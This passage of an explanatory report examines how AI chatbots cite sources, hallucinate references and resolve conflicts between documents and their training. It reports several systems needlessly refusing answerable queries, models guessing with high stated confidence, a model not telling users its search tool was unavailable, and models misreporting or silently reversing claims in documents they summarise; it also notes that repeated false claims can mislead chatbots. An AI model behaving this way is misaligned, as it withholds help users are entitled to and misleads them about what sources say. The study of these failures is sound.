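These rates all measure how well citations support an answer, which may have little to do with whether the answer is good. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each HealthBench question. The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. The combined score had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well the citations supported the overview, and overviews without citations scored about the same as the rest.

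One likely reason is that most of the lost points, including 89% of those lost for accuracy, were for things the overviews left out, and a support check covers only what an answer contains. It would also miss one-sidedness, and between 55% and 95% of the research agents' answers to debate questions presented only one side. But some overviews did include things they shouldn't have. For 2,065 of the health questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews made at least one such claim.

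### Broken and misdirected links

A user can check a claim only if the link works. In CJR's test, 154 of the 200 citations from Grok 3 led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's responses had invented or broken links. Grok 2 tended to link to a publisher's homepage instead of the article.

Other links led to copies of the original articles. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News version of a *USA Today* article, although *USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects web pages for it. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies for three of ten *Texas Tribune* articles, even though the two organisations were partners. A copy may support the claim as well as the original, but the publisher loses the credit and the visit, and the reader may miss later corrections.

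Invented web addresses seem to be a much smaller problem in some newer systems. When Xu and colleagues collected the pages that AI Overviews cited, excluding social media, they were able to get text from more than 99% of them. If the software copies addresses from its search results, the model can't invent them.

A working link can still lead to the wrong document. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a study in which three models, all with web search, wrote 270 reviews of cardiology research. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main database of medical papers. GPT-5.5 got 11.5% of its references wrong, Claude Opus 4.8 29.2% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 29.6%. In 77% of the errors, the model gave a real PubMed number that belonged to a different article, while only 0.6% of the errors were outright fabrications.

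In *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, Shi reports a similarly wide range among six medical research systems, which hallucinated between 2.9% and 36.8% of their references. Software can catch many of these errors. In the cardiology study, an automated checker found 60 of the 62 bad references in an expert-labelled set and wrongly flagged about three of the 208 good ones. However, checking that a reference's number matches its title is much easier than judging whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it.

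### Needless refusals

In the grant example, the strict chatbot says "not found" because its rule requires it. Commercial systems also refuse to answer for reasons that have little to do with what their sources contain.

Copilot declined more of CJR's queries than it answered, even though none of the 20 publishers blocked its crawler and it could in theory have read every article. Gemini declined some queries about excerpts that appeared to be political, even when the publisher allowed its crawler.

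Reddit Answers refused about 75% of the real posts that Goyal and colleagues first submitted word for word, because the posts were too long. They had a median length of 162 words, and in practice the system answered only inputs shorter than about 100. The researchers then had a model condense posts into short questions, and collected 30,000 answers from 10,000 of these questions. Reddit evidently had plenty of material on these subjects, but people who explained their situation in full would usually have received no answer.

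NewsGuard's 35% was about double its figure from a year earlier. Over that year, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers had given chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions. Both changes made the chatbots more useful and accurate on some prompts but also led them to spread more falsehoods.

CJR found the same trade-off when it compared free and paid products. Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 identified more articles correctly than their free counterparts, but they also gave more wrong answers, mainly because they answered when they should have declined. ChatGPT never declined. It misidentified 134 of 200 articles and expressed doubt in only 15 responses.

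A system should ideally decline to answer when its sources are weakest, but Google's AI Overviews don't consistently do this. Xu and colleagues found that overviews appeared for 7.5% of political searches, compared with 13.7% of searches overall, even though claims in the political overviews were better supported than average. Google may have reasons other than accuracy to be careful about politics. On the health questions that Agnoli and colleagues asked, an overview appeared 96.4% of the time. The overviews cited no sources for 17.6% of high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones. A citation-bound system would have declined to answer those questions.

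Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to turn overviews off when a question is too complex or risky, or to have them refer the user to a doctor instead of giving advice. The choice between the two options matters most in emergencies. On 413 questions that called for an emergency referral, 94.9% of the overviews directed the person to care with appropriate urgency. Turning overviews off would lose those referrals, while limiting them to a referral could keep them.

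## What independent inference adds and where it fails

When no source states the answer, a chatbot can still draw on several abilities, and a hard question may need all of them.

The simplest benefit of independent inference is recall. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models only the citation of a US court case and five statements of what the court might have decided. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right one 74% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, so it had evidently learned a good deal of case law in training.

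Step-by-step reasoning helps when a model hasn't memorized the answer. The model writes out intermediate results, and each one becomes context for the next. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Models receive text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, and spelling the word out gave R1 separate letters to count.

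For more complex arithmetic, a model can write a short program, have other software run it, and then read the result. It can also combine information from different documents, as the grant chatbot does with the guide and the register.

One problem in black-hole physics is to calculate a quantity called the Page time in a four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. A solver has to find or remember that paper, adapt its equations, write a program to solve them and interpret the output. One of its authors needed about a day to do this.

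### Calculations with no published answer

The black-hole problem is one of 50 in *TheoPhysEval* that Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected from specialists in theoretical physics. As far as the researchers know, none of the answers was public when they ran the test, so a chatbot that could answer only from cited sources would have had to reply "not found" to all 50. They gave each problem to five AI agents (models that can use tools such as a programming environment), once with web search and once without.

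| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra cost less than $3 per problem on average. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists about several more apparent mistakes by Astra, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected versions. A citation-bound chatbot would have repeated those errors, with accurate citations, if its collection had contained the original solutions.

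Web search made little difference, and each agent was run only once, so the small gaps could be chance. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature, which a person would have to look up. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of that literature.

Using a source sometimes caused a model to make a mistake. On one problem, Opus found a relevant paper and used the paper's starting conditions instead of those in the question. It didn't make that mistake without the web. On the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM applied the paper's five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. But without the web, Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible.

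The problems extend known techniques to new cases, and solving them doesn't require an original theory. Some specialists had used AI to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked to the models' developers. Because they graded only the final numbers, a correct result doesn't prove that every step was sound.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) marked answers to physics problems part by part in *PHYRD* and got lower scores. In their 43 "Discover" problems, the models had to work out what follows when the conditions of a theory change. Without tools, the five models tested completely solved between 19% and 74% of these problems. Tools helped four of the models solve more, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained.

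### A proof in place of a citation

In mathematics, software can check the reasoning itself. Mathematicians and models can write proofs in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a program to confirm that each step follows from the ones before. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. If the proof passes, readers don't have to trust whoever wrote it or know where the ideas came from.

Chandra and colleagues list the "dying percolation conjecture" among the open problems solved by AI agents. It concerns an infinite grid in which each link between neighbouring points is open with probability *p*. Below a critical value of *p*, the open links form only finite clusters, and above it they form an infinite one. The conjecture is that there is no infinite cluster exactly at the critical value, in any dimension from two upwards. A 2026 proof in Lean settles it, and Anthropic hosts the proof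 in a public collection.

No earlier source contained the answer, so a citation could not have supported it. The Lean check also gives a stronger guarantee than a citation to a page that may be wrong, but people still need to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the conjecture.

Few questions people ask chatbots have this form. Lean could verify that the period from 10 March 2025 to 1 February 2027 is shorter than 24 months, but the charity needs the guide to confirm that the funder requires 24 months.

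### Invented facts and references

Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles, with the years 2005 and 2007. All three titles and years were wrong. None of the chatbots had searched the web, and each answer looked like an ordinary reference.

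In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers for a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. By October 2026, a public database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026, according to Demir. The growth partly reflects more people using AI, so it doesn't show that models are getting worse. But Demir also cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall.

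In 933 of those court matters, someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) links this kind of error to retrieval. Legal AI systems without retrieval tended to invent cases, while those with it tend to cite real documents that are outdated or incomplete.

Models are more likely to make things up about some subjects than others. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some obscure and some fictitious. The models declined to answer more often when the item was fictitious than when it was obscure. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure items appear in the training data just often enough to prompt a guess.

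Models also vary widely in how readily they decline to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. The models made something up 33.6% of the time overall, but individual rates ranged from 0.5% to 92%. The best was GPT-5-nano, a small model that had the highest hallucination rate in the main test by Fan and colleagues. A model can apparently be good at recognising made-up names and still be inaccurate about real but obscure things.

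### Errors that carry forward

In the grant example, a chatbot that remembered the funder's old rule could reason correctly from it and still give a wrong answer. In longer work, an early mistake can affect many later steps that are themselves valid. In the physics test, GLM made a sign error near the start of a set of linked problems and carried it into the rest. It made this error only in the attempt with web access, which is the main reason it scored higher without the web.

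Conversations have the same weakness, because the model processes its earlier answers again each time it replies. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, depending on the model. Hallucination rates rose with each turn in the fields where models had to cite sources but fell in coding, probably because the coding requests became narrower.

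The user may supply a false premise. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without a lawyer often describe their problem using popular misconceptions, and that a model will probably build its answer on them. Anthropic has tested how often its models reject a false premise. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results, Claude Mythos Preview did so honestly in 80.0% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 76.0% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 56.7%. Anthropic has since released newer models.

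### Confidence and the reward for guessing

Users could cope with these errors more easily if models sounded less sure when wrong. Demir tested models on 5,314 excerpts from court opinions. For each excerpt, the model had to pick the cited case's holding (a statement of what the court decided) from five options, or answer "none of these". In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". The six general models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna did so 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91% in those wrong picks.

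Those were mostly small, cheap models, and the main test ran them with little reasoning, so stronger models might do better. Ignoring every answer for which Luna stated a confidence below 90% cut the number of wrong picks considerably, but a user would need questions with known answers to find out that 90% was a good cut-off.

Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a holding in 30% of the items where none was correct. But it declined to answer 26% of the items that had a correct holding, while each general model declined fewer than 8%.

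Kalai and colleagues trace overconfident guessing to how developers train and grade models. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It can learn grammar from patterns that recur constantly, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, their theory predicts that a model at this stage will make up at least 20% of birthdays, even if the data contain no errors. They published a version of the argument in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

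Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong, but most tests discourage this. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing then scores higher on average than abstaining, even if the guess is a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

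They propose that tests announce a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. One that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

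The same incentive applies to chatbots that search the web. When a search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores better on such tests than an admission of failure. A developer who wants a chatbot that answers only from cited sources to abstain therefore has to reward it for abstaining as well as supply sources.

The calculation shows which behaviour the tests reward, but not how much of today's guessing they have caused. The wide spread in the microbe test suggests that developers have a good deal of control over how much their models guess. More knowledge doesn't necessarily reduce guessing. On a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, GPT-5.5 gave more correct answers than its competitors, but it also gave wrong answers more often and declined to answer less often, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*.

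### The same model with and without the web

Fan and colleagues tested two models both ways on difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, with two follow-up questions in each conversation. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim. Another model looked up the sources and counted a claim as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't contain the claim. For coding, it judged each answer as a whole and counted it as a hallucination if it used a software package or function that didn't exist.

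| Hallucination rate (%) | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no web | GPT-5.2 Thinking, web | Claude Opus 4.5, no web | Claude Opus 4.5, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Coding | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Outside coding, these figures measure whether the cited reference supports the claim, so a true claim with a bad reference counts as a failure. Answers from memory therefore look worse than they would on a test of truth alone.

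Search was much better at preventing invented references than at making models report their sources accurately. On the research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still didn't support 51.6% of its claims, down from 73.8%. The models couldn't open PDFs from the search results, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. Opus cited more encyclopaedia-type pages, which probably helps explain why its share of unsupported claims fell much further, from 83.9% to 29.5%.

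The questions were meant to be hard, so these are not everyday error rates. Fan and colleagues note that on LongFact, which covers well-documented subjects, GPT-5 models hallucinate only about 1% of the time even without web access.

Google's FACTS tests also show higher scores with search. Hacks/Hackers reports that Claude 4.5 Opus scored about 43 points higher with search than from memory, and GPT-5 about 22 points higher. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest of the three from memory, did only about seven points better with search. However, the memory and search tests use different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

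All of these models date from 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a current model but doesn't give separate error rates with and without web access. It reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. OpenAI also gave both models tasks that would normally need a search, but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra did. Without that warning, a user may assume that an answer from the model's memory is based on current web pages.

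The web seems to help most when an answer depends on an obscure fact. It helped much less with the physics problems, where the strongest models already knew most of the formulas and the hard part was using them.

### Source-based products against general models

Companies that sell research tools to lawyers and doctors often promote curated sources as the reason to choose their tools over a general chatbot. Independent tests give this claim mixed support. The tests compare whole products, which differ in their models, searches and instructions as well as their sources.

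*Legal RAG Hallucinations*, an early Stanford test by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but some companies had been marketing such tools as free of hallucinations.

By July 2025 the gap in accuracy had closed, at least among the products tested in Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). The company, which evaluates AI systems, put 200 questions about US law to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT with web search, and to practising lawyers who worked without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. On the questions the products could answer, the specialist tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT.

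The specialist tools scored six points higher on average for citation quality. ChatGPT scored higher in only one category, questions that depended on the latest guidance. It could search the open web, while legal tools often search only their own databases.

When ChatGPT couldn't find a particular law or judgment, it told the user so. A chatbot limited to cited sources would have stopped there, but ChatGPT went on to answer from memory, and these answers sometimes received partial credit.

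The results may not apply to the legal tools that most firms use. Vals let companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that important companies stayed out and at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. At least one participant is also a Vals customer. The questions specified which jurisdiction to search, which made finding sources easier than in practice.

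In medicine, Vishwanath and colleagues make the largest claim for general models in *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026). They compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools made for clinicians. The test had 500 exam questions, 500 items from HealthBench and 100 real questions from physicians. Twelve clinicians judged the answers to the physicians' questions without knowing which system had produced them.

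TechTarget reports that general models came out ahead in all three parts. On the exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, GPT 94.2% and Claude 90.2%, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. Claude beat OpenEvidence by less than a point, so the choice of general model mattered more on this part than whether the product was specialised. An earlier version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), reached the same conclusion with older general models.

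The design may have favoured the general models. Exam questions test knowledge and reasoning more than the ability to find a current guideline, and these had been public for years, so the models may have been trained on them. Physicians had originally put the 100 real questions to a general-purpose model. The specialised tools may also run on weaker models, and if so, the comparison would show little about the value of their sources. A reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) accepted that general models may well score highly on such tests, but objected that "fundamental flaws" in the study undermined its conclusions.

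Other physicians who compared answers side by side have preferred a specialised tool to general models, so the ranking remains open. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, considers how either kind affects patients a more important question than which product ranks higher.

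## When the source and the model's memory disagree

A chatbot that uses both documents and memory needs a way to handle contradictions between them. Many such knowledge conflicts arise because the world changes after training ends. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football World Cup. A model trained before the 2026 final learned that Argentina were the champions, and a later page reports that Spain beat them. The chatbot should follow the page in this case, but it should follow its memory if the page contains a typing error or a planted falsehood.

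The chatbot can also report both answers, search for more evidence or abstain. The best response depends partly on why the answers differ. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) describes a dataset of real Google results that people labelled by type of conflict, including outdated information and differences of opinion. A more recent page will often settle a question about who holds a title. When experts disagree, reporting both views is usually more honest than picking one.

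### An ideal answer, by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a claim is true after new evidence arrives. Suppose the model's memory favours a 12-month registration requirement for the grant (call this X) over a 24-month one (Y) by 9 to 1. A page on the funder's website gives 24 months. Pages like it would do so 95% of the time if Y were true, and 2% of the time if X were true. Then

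P(Y | page) = (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.095 / 0.113 ≈ 84%.

Now suppose the 24-month figure comes from a forum post instead, with rates of 60% and 20%:

P(Y | post) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%.

A chatbot with a fixed rule does badly in one case or the other:

| Source of the 24-month figure | Chance that Y is true | Error rate if it always follows the source | Error rate if it always follows memory |
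|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's page | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Forum post | 25% | 75% | 25% |

The weight a page deserves depends on how much likelier it is to give 24 months if that is the rule than if it isn't. This ratio is 95/2, or 47.5, for the funder's page and 3 for the forum post. The odds from memory are 9 to 1 in favour of X, so the ratio has to exceed 9 for Y to become the likelier answer. If those odds were 99 to 1, even the funder's page would raise the probability of Y to only about 32%.

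The chatbot's answer should depend on the stakes as well as the probability. At 84%, it could reasonably tell the charity that the requirement is 24 months and link to the page. If the question were about a drug dose, a 16% chance of error would justify another search.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) illustrates how treating all sources alike can hurt performance. It tested a system that used Bayes' rule to update an AI agent's stored facts. When the system assumed every statement was equally reliable, it scored 67.1, against 73.5 for simply keeping the latest statement. When the assumed reliability matched each source's actual reliability, it scored 100, against 74.3 for keeping the latest statement. The method failed when false statements sounded confident and true ones sounded hesitant.

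### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats 12 and 24 months as the only possible rules, but the funder may have changed the requirement to 18. It also assumes that the model's 9-to-1 confidence is justified, which is often untrue. GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence, for example, averaged 91% when it picked the wrong court holding. Finally, the calculation requires knowing how often each kind of page is right, which is rarely possible for a page from the open web.

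The calculation also assumes that, whatever the true rule is, an error in the model's memory makes an error on the page no more or less likely. This assumption fails if the model learned its figure from last year's edition of the same guide. A difference between the two figures then probably means that the funder changed the rule, so the page deserves more trust than the calculation suggests.

Independence matters just as much when several pages agree. Two independent forum posts giving 24 months would raise Y from 25% to 50%, and three would raise it to 75%. If two of the three posts copied the third, Y should stay at 25%.

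A developer might therefore tell the model to count each source only once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested that instruction on made-up problems for which they could calculate the exact probability. Each problem had two sources with three reports each, and each report was right 65% of the time. When three reports from a source agreed, they gave as much evidence as three independent reports if their errors were unrelated, and as much as one if they were copies. If the errors were partly linked, the three reports gave as much evidence as 1.7 independent reports, or 1.3 when the link was closer.

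Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly. On the problems where the reports' errors were unrelated, this moved their answers further from the correct probability because they ignored good evidence. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction on those problems, but it did better when the reports were copies. The prompts included information about how closely the reports were linked, which real web pages don't provide.

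Models can also misjudge the strength of a single piece of evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models changed their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule, but every model tested changed them too little. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested whether small open models would trust an unreliable source less from the start and drop its claim once other evidence contradicted it, as an ideal reasoner would. Gemma-3-12B discounted the source but did not drop the claim, Qwen3-8B dropped the claim but did not discount the source, and Llama-3.1-8B did neither.

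### Testing models with altered documents

To study conflicts, researchers change a fact in a document and see whether the model answers from the document or from memory. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated this in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* by swapping names, dates and numbers. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

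They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and defined a memorisation ratio:

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of answers that match the original passage and *p*ₛ the share that match the altered one. On questions from the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest, which had 11 billion parameters. These models were far smaller than today's chatbots, and the researchers had trained them specifically to answer questions.

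*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested general chatbots on 1,294 questions, using documents whose answers had been altered by varying amounts. When the document gave a wrong answer to a question the model could answer correctly without it, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 31%. Over three years, the main concern had shifted from models ignoring documents to models relying on them too readily.

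The type of document explains part of the change. A swapped name often clashes with the rest of the passage, while a fluent passage written around a false claim has no such clash. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that this difference between documents accounts for much of the apparent contradiction between earlier studies.

### A test of five recent models

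Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions, such as who directed a film, and divided them into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each question came with one false sentence, stated confidently. For example, a model might read that David Nutter directed an obscure film that Gus Trikonis actually directed.

In one condition, the model received only the false sentence and the question. In another, it had answered the question earlier in the conversation, and the user then told it that a new source contradicted its answer. For 100 of the questions, the instructions also told the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge.

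| Share of answers that followed the false sentence | Sentence alone | After own answer, obscure subjects | After own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

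When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer almost every time, as a citation-bound chatbot is supposed to. Telling the models to use their own knowledge made a bigger difference than anything else in the study, but DeepSeek and Llama still often followed the document's false sentence.

Most of the models were less likely to follow a false sentence if they had already answered. For GPT-5.5, this was true only when the earlier answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation. It then followed the false sentence 84% of the time, compared with 98% when the prompt merely told it what it had said before. For DeepSeek and Llama, being told was enough to cut the rates to 80% and 70%, respectively.

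These percentages don't show how often models gave up correct answers. Without any document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they were swapping one wrong answer for another. The false sentences had no named author or publisher, whereas many web pages would give a model more information for judging their reliability. Newer models have replaced most of those in the test.

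### What makes a model follow the source

The less plausible an altered fact is, the less likely a model is to adopt it. In one question from Wu and colleagues, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. When the document gave the correct dose, GPT-4o adopted it. When the researchers changed the document's figure to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg, it kept to 20 mg. Editors are likely to make plausible errors, and readers are likely to miss them.

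Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found the same pattern in GPT-5.2. They told it to answer multiple-choice questions from memory and ignore the accompanying passage. It scored 89% when the passage agreed with its memory, 72% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 34% when the contradiction was plausible. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, an implausible passage gave a dance party as the cause, and a plausible one gave the planet's gravity.

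Sun and colleagues also told GPT-5.2 to rely only on the passage. It scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on passages that agreed with its memory. So telling a model to use only the source doesn't guarantee that it will report a surprising source correctly, even though Jeripity Venkata found near-perfect compliance in tests with single sentences.

A model's confidence in its own answer also matters. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that a model gave to its answer before seeing a document. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the model became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject. Four of Jeripity Venkata's five models likewise resisted the false sentence more strongly when the subject was well known, but this effect was weak at best in Gemini. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models on false statements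 such as "The capital of Poland is London", and only 17 showed a clear link between resistance and how often the country's name appears in text.

Augenstein reports that models were especially hard to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted their resistance better than the popularity of its subject did. If deployed chatbots behave the same way, they will tend to reject updates where their memory is most likely to be out of date. Jeripity Venkata measured change by the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, and found no such effect. But who directed a film doesn't change however often its entry is edited, so this test could easily have missed the effect.

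Models also respond to how authoritative a source looks. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 open models pairs of contradictory tables about fictional people, places and organisations, so the models had no memory of the facts. The models generally favoured a table when it was attributed to a government agency or a newspaper rather than a private person or a social media account. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

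That preference is a sensible starting point, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse it. The repetition added no evidence, so this is double counting, as in the forum example. It also gives anyone who wants to mislead a chatbot a reason to publish the same claim many times.

Whether a model answers from the source or from memory can depend on things unrelated to the evidence. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rephrasing a question, for instance by starting it with "Of course", could change how often a model answered from memory by 80 percentage points or more.

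### Reporting both answers, or neither

When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most of the models seldom chose it, even when the two tables had no named sources and so gave no basis for a decision. Llama-3.1 8B gave that option an average probability of 1.5%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest, 59%, which fell to 46% when the tables had named sources.

Models don't reliably report both answers either. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 two contradictory passages and expected it to recognise both answers as possible. It scored 60 out of 100 when both passages were plausible and 67 when one was not. A chatbot that shows only one of two plausible answers hides the conflict from the user.

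### Changing the prompt

Developers can most easily shift the balance between the source and the model's memory by changing the instructions. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) found that telling a model to check a document before using it can backfire. They wrote a true, a false and an uninformative passage for each of 3,629 questions about news events. One prompt let the model use both the passage and its memory to give its own best answer. Another told it to assess the passage's reliability and then either answer from the passage or abstain.

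These are the results for two of the models on events from before their training ended:

| Model and prompt | Adopted the false answer from a false passage | Gave the correct answer from a true passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, use both | 43% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1, check the passage | 75% | 63% |
| o4-mini, use both | 34% | 86% |
| o4-mini, check the passage | 87% | 64% |

The checking prompt made both models do worse with both true and false passages. One question was which caucus two members of the US Congress had tried to form in 2021. o4-mini abstained when given a true passage naming the America First Caucus, but repeated the false name when given a passage naming the "Freedom First Caucus".

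The prompt combined a request to check with a rule that the answer must come from the passage, and the rule seems to be the main reason the models did worse. On a set of more recent events, giving the passage priority without any check made the models adopt more false answers, and adding the check reduced the number somewhat.

A different prompt warned that the passage might mislead and told the model to put its own knowledge first. It restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the answers that models had abandoned under the checking prompt, and accuracy on true passages changed by less than one percentage point. But those questions were about past events, so their answers don't change. If a grant requirement has changed since training, a prompt that favours memory could lead the model to give the old rule.

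A prompt can't make a model recall facts it didn't learn in training. On events after its training, GPT-5.1 adopted 92% of the false answers even when it was allowed to use its own knowledge. For recent news, a second independent source would help more than another instruction.

### Changing the training

Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to their model's training data and counted the altered answer as correct. On questions from the original training set, the memorisation ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on questions from a different dataset with unaltered passages also rose, from 21.4% to 25.8%. However, a model trained this way has learned to answer "Taiwan" when the passage names Taiwan, so a false source will usually produce a false answer.

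Training can also lead a model to favour its memory over the source. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Zahraei, Singh and colleagues asked models to summarise pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim faithfully in about 99% of cases when it matched what the model had learned, and in 67% when it didn't. When asked to reason first, the model was faithful to only 10% of the documents that contradicted what it had learned, often treating them as satire or a thought experiment.

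Zahraei and colleagues traced much of this to the training stage that uses preferences between answers. For the open model Tulu-3 70B, the gap between the two kinds of document grew from 4 to 31 points at that stage. With documents that made unsafe or biased claims, the share of summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6% to 47%. Sonnet 4.6 almost never did this and usually refused instead, which at least shows the reader that something is wrong. Although the reversed claim may be true, the summary misreports the document and would mislead a fact-checker who needs to know what a hoax claims.

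Training can also make models less affected by repetition. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect by up to 79% while preserving at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources. This helps when a wrong claim comes from many copies of a weak source, but not when it comes from an official source.

### Context-aware decoding

A developer with access to a model's internal scores can change how it picks each word, without any retraining. In context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, software computes the model's scores for the next word twice, once with the document and once without. It then exaggerates the difference:

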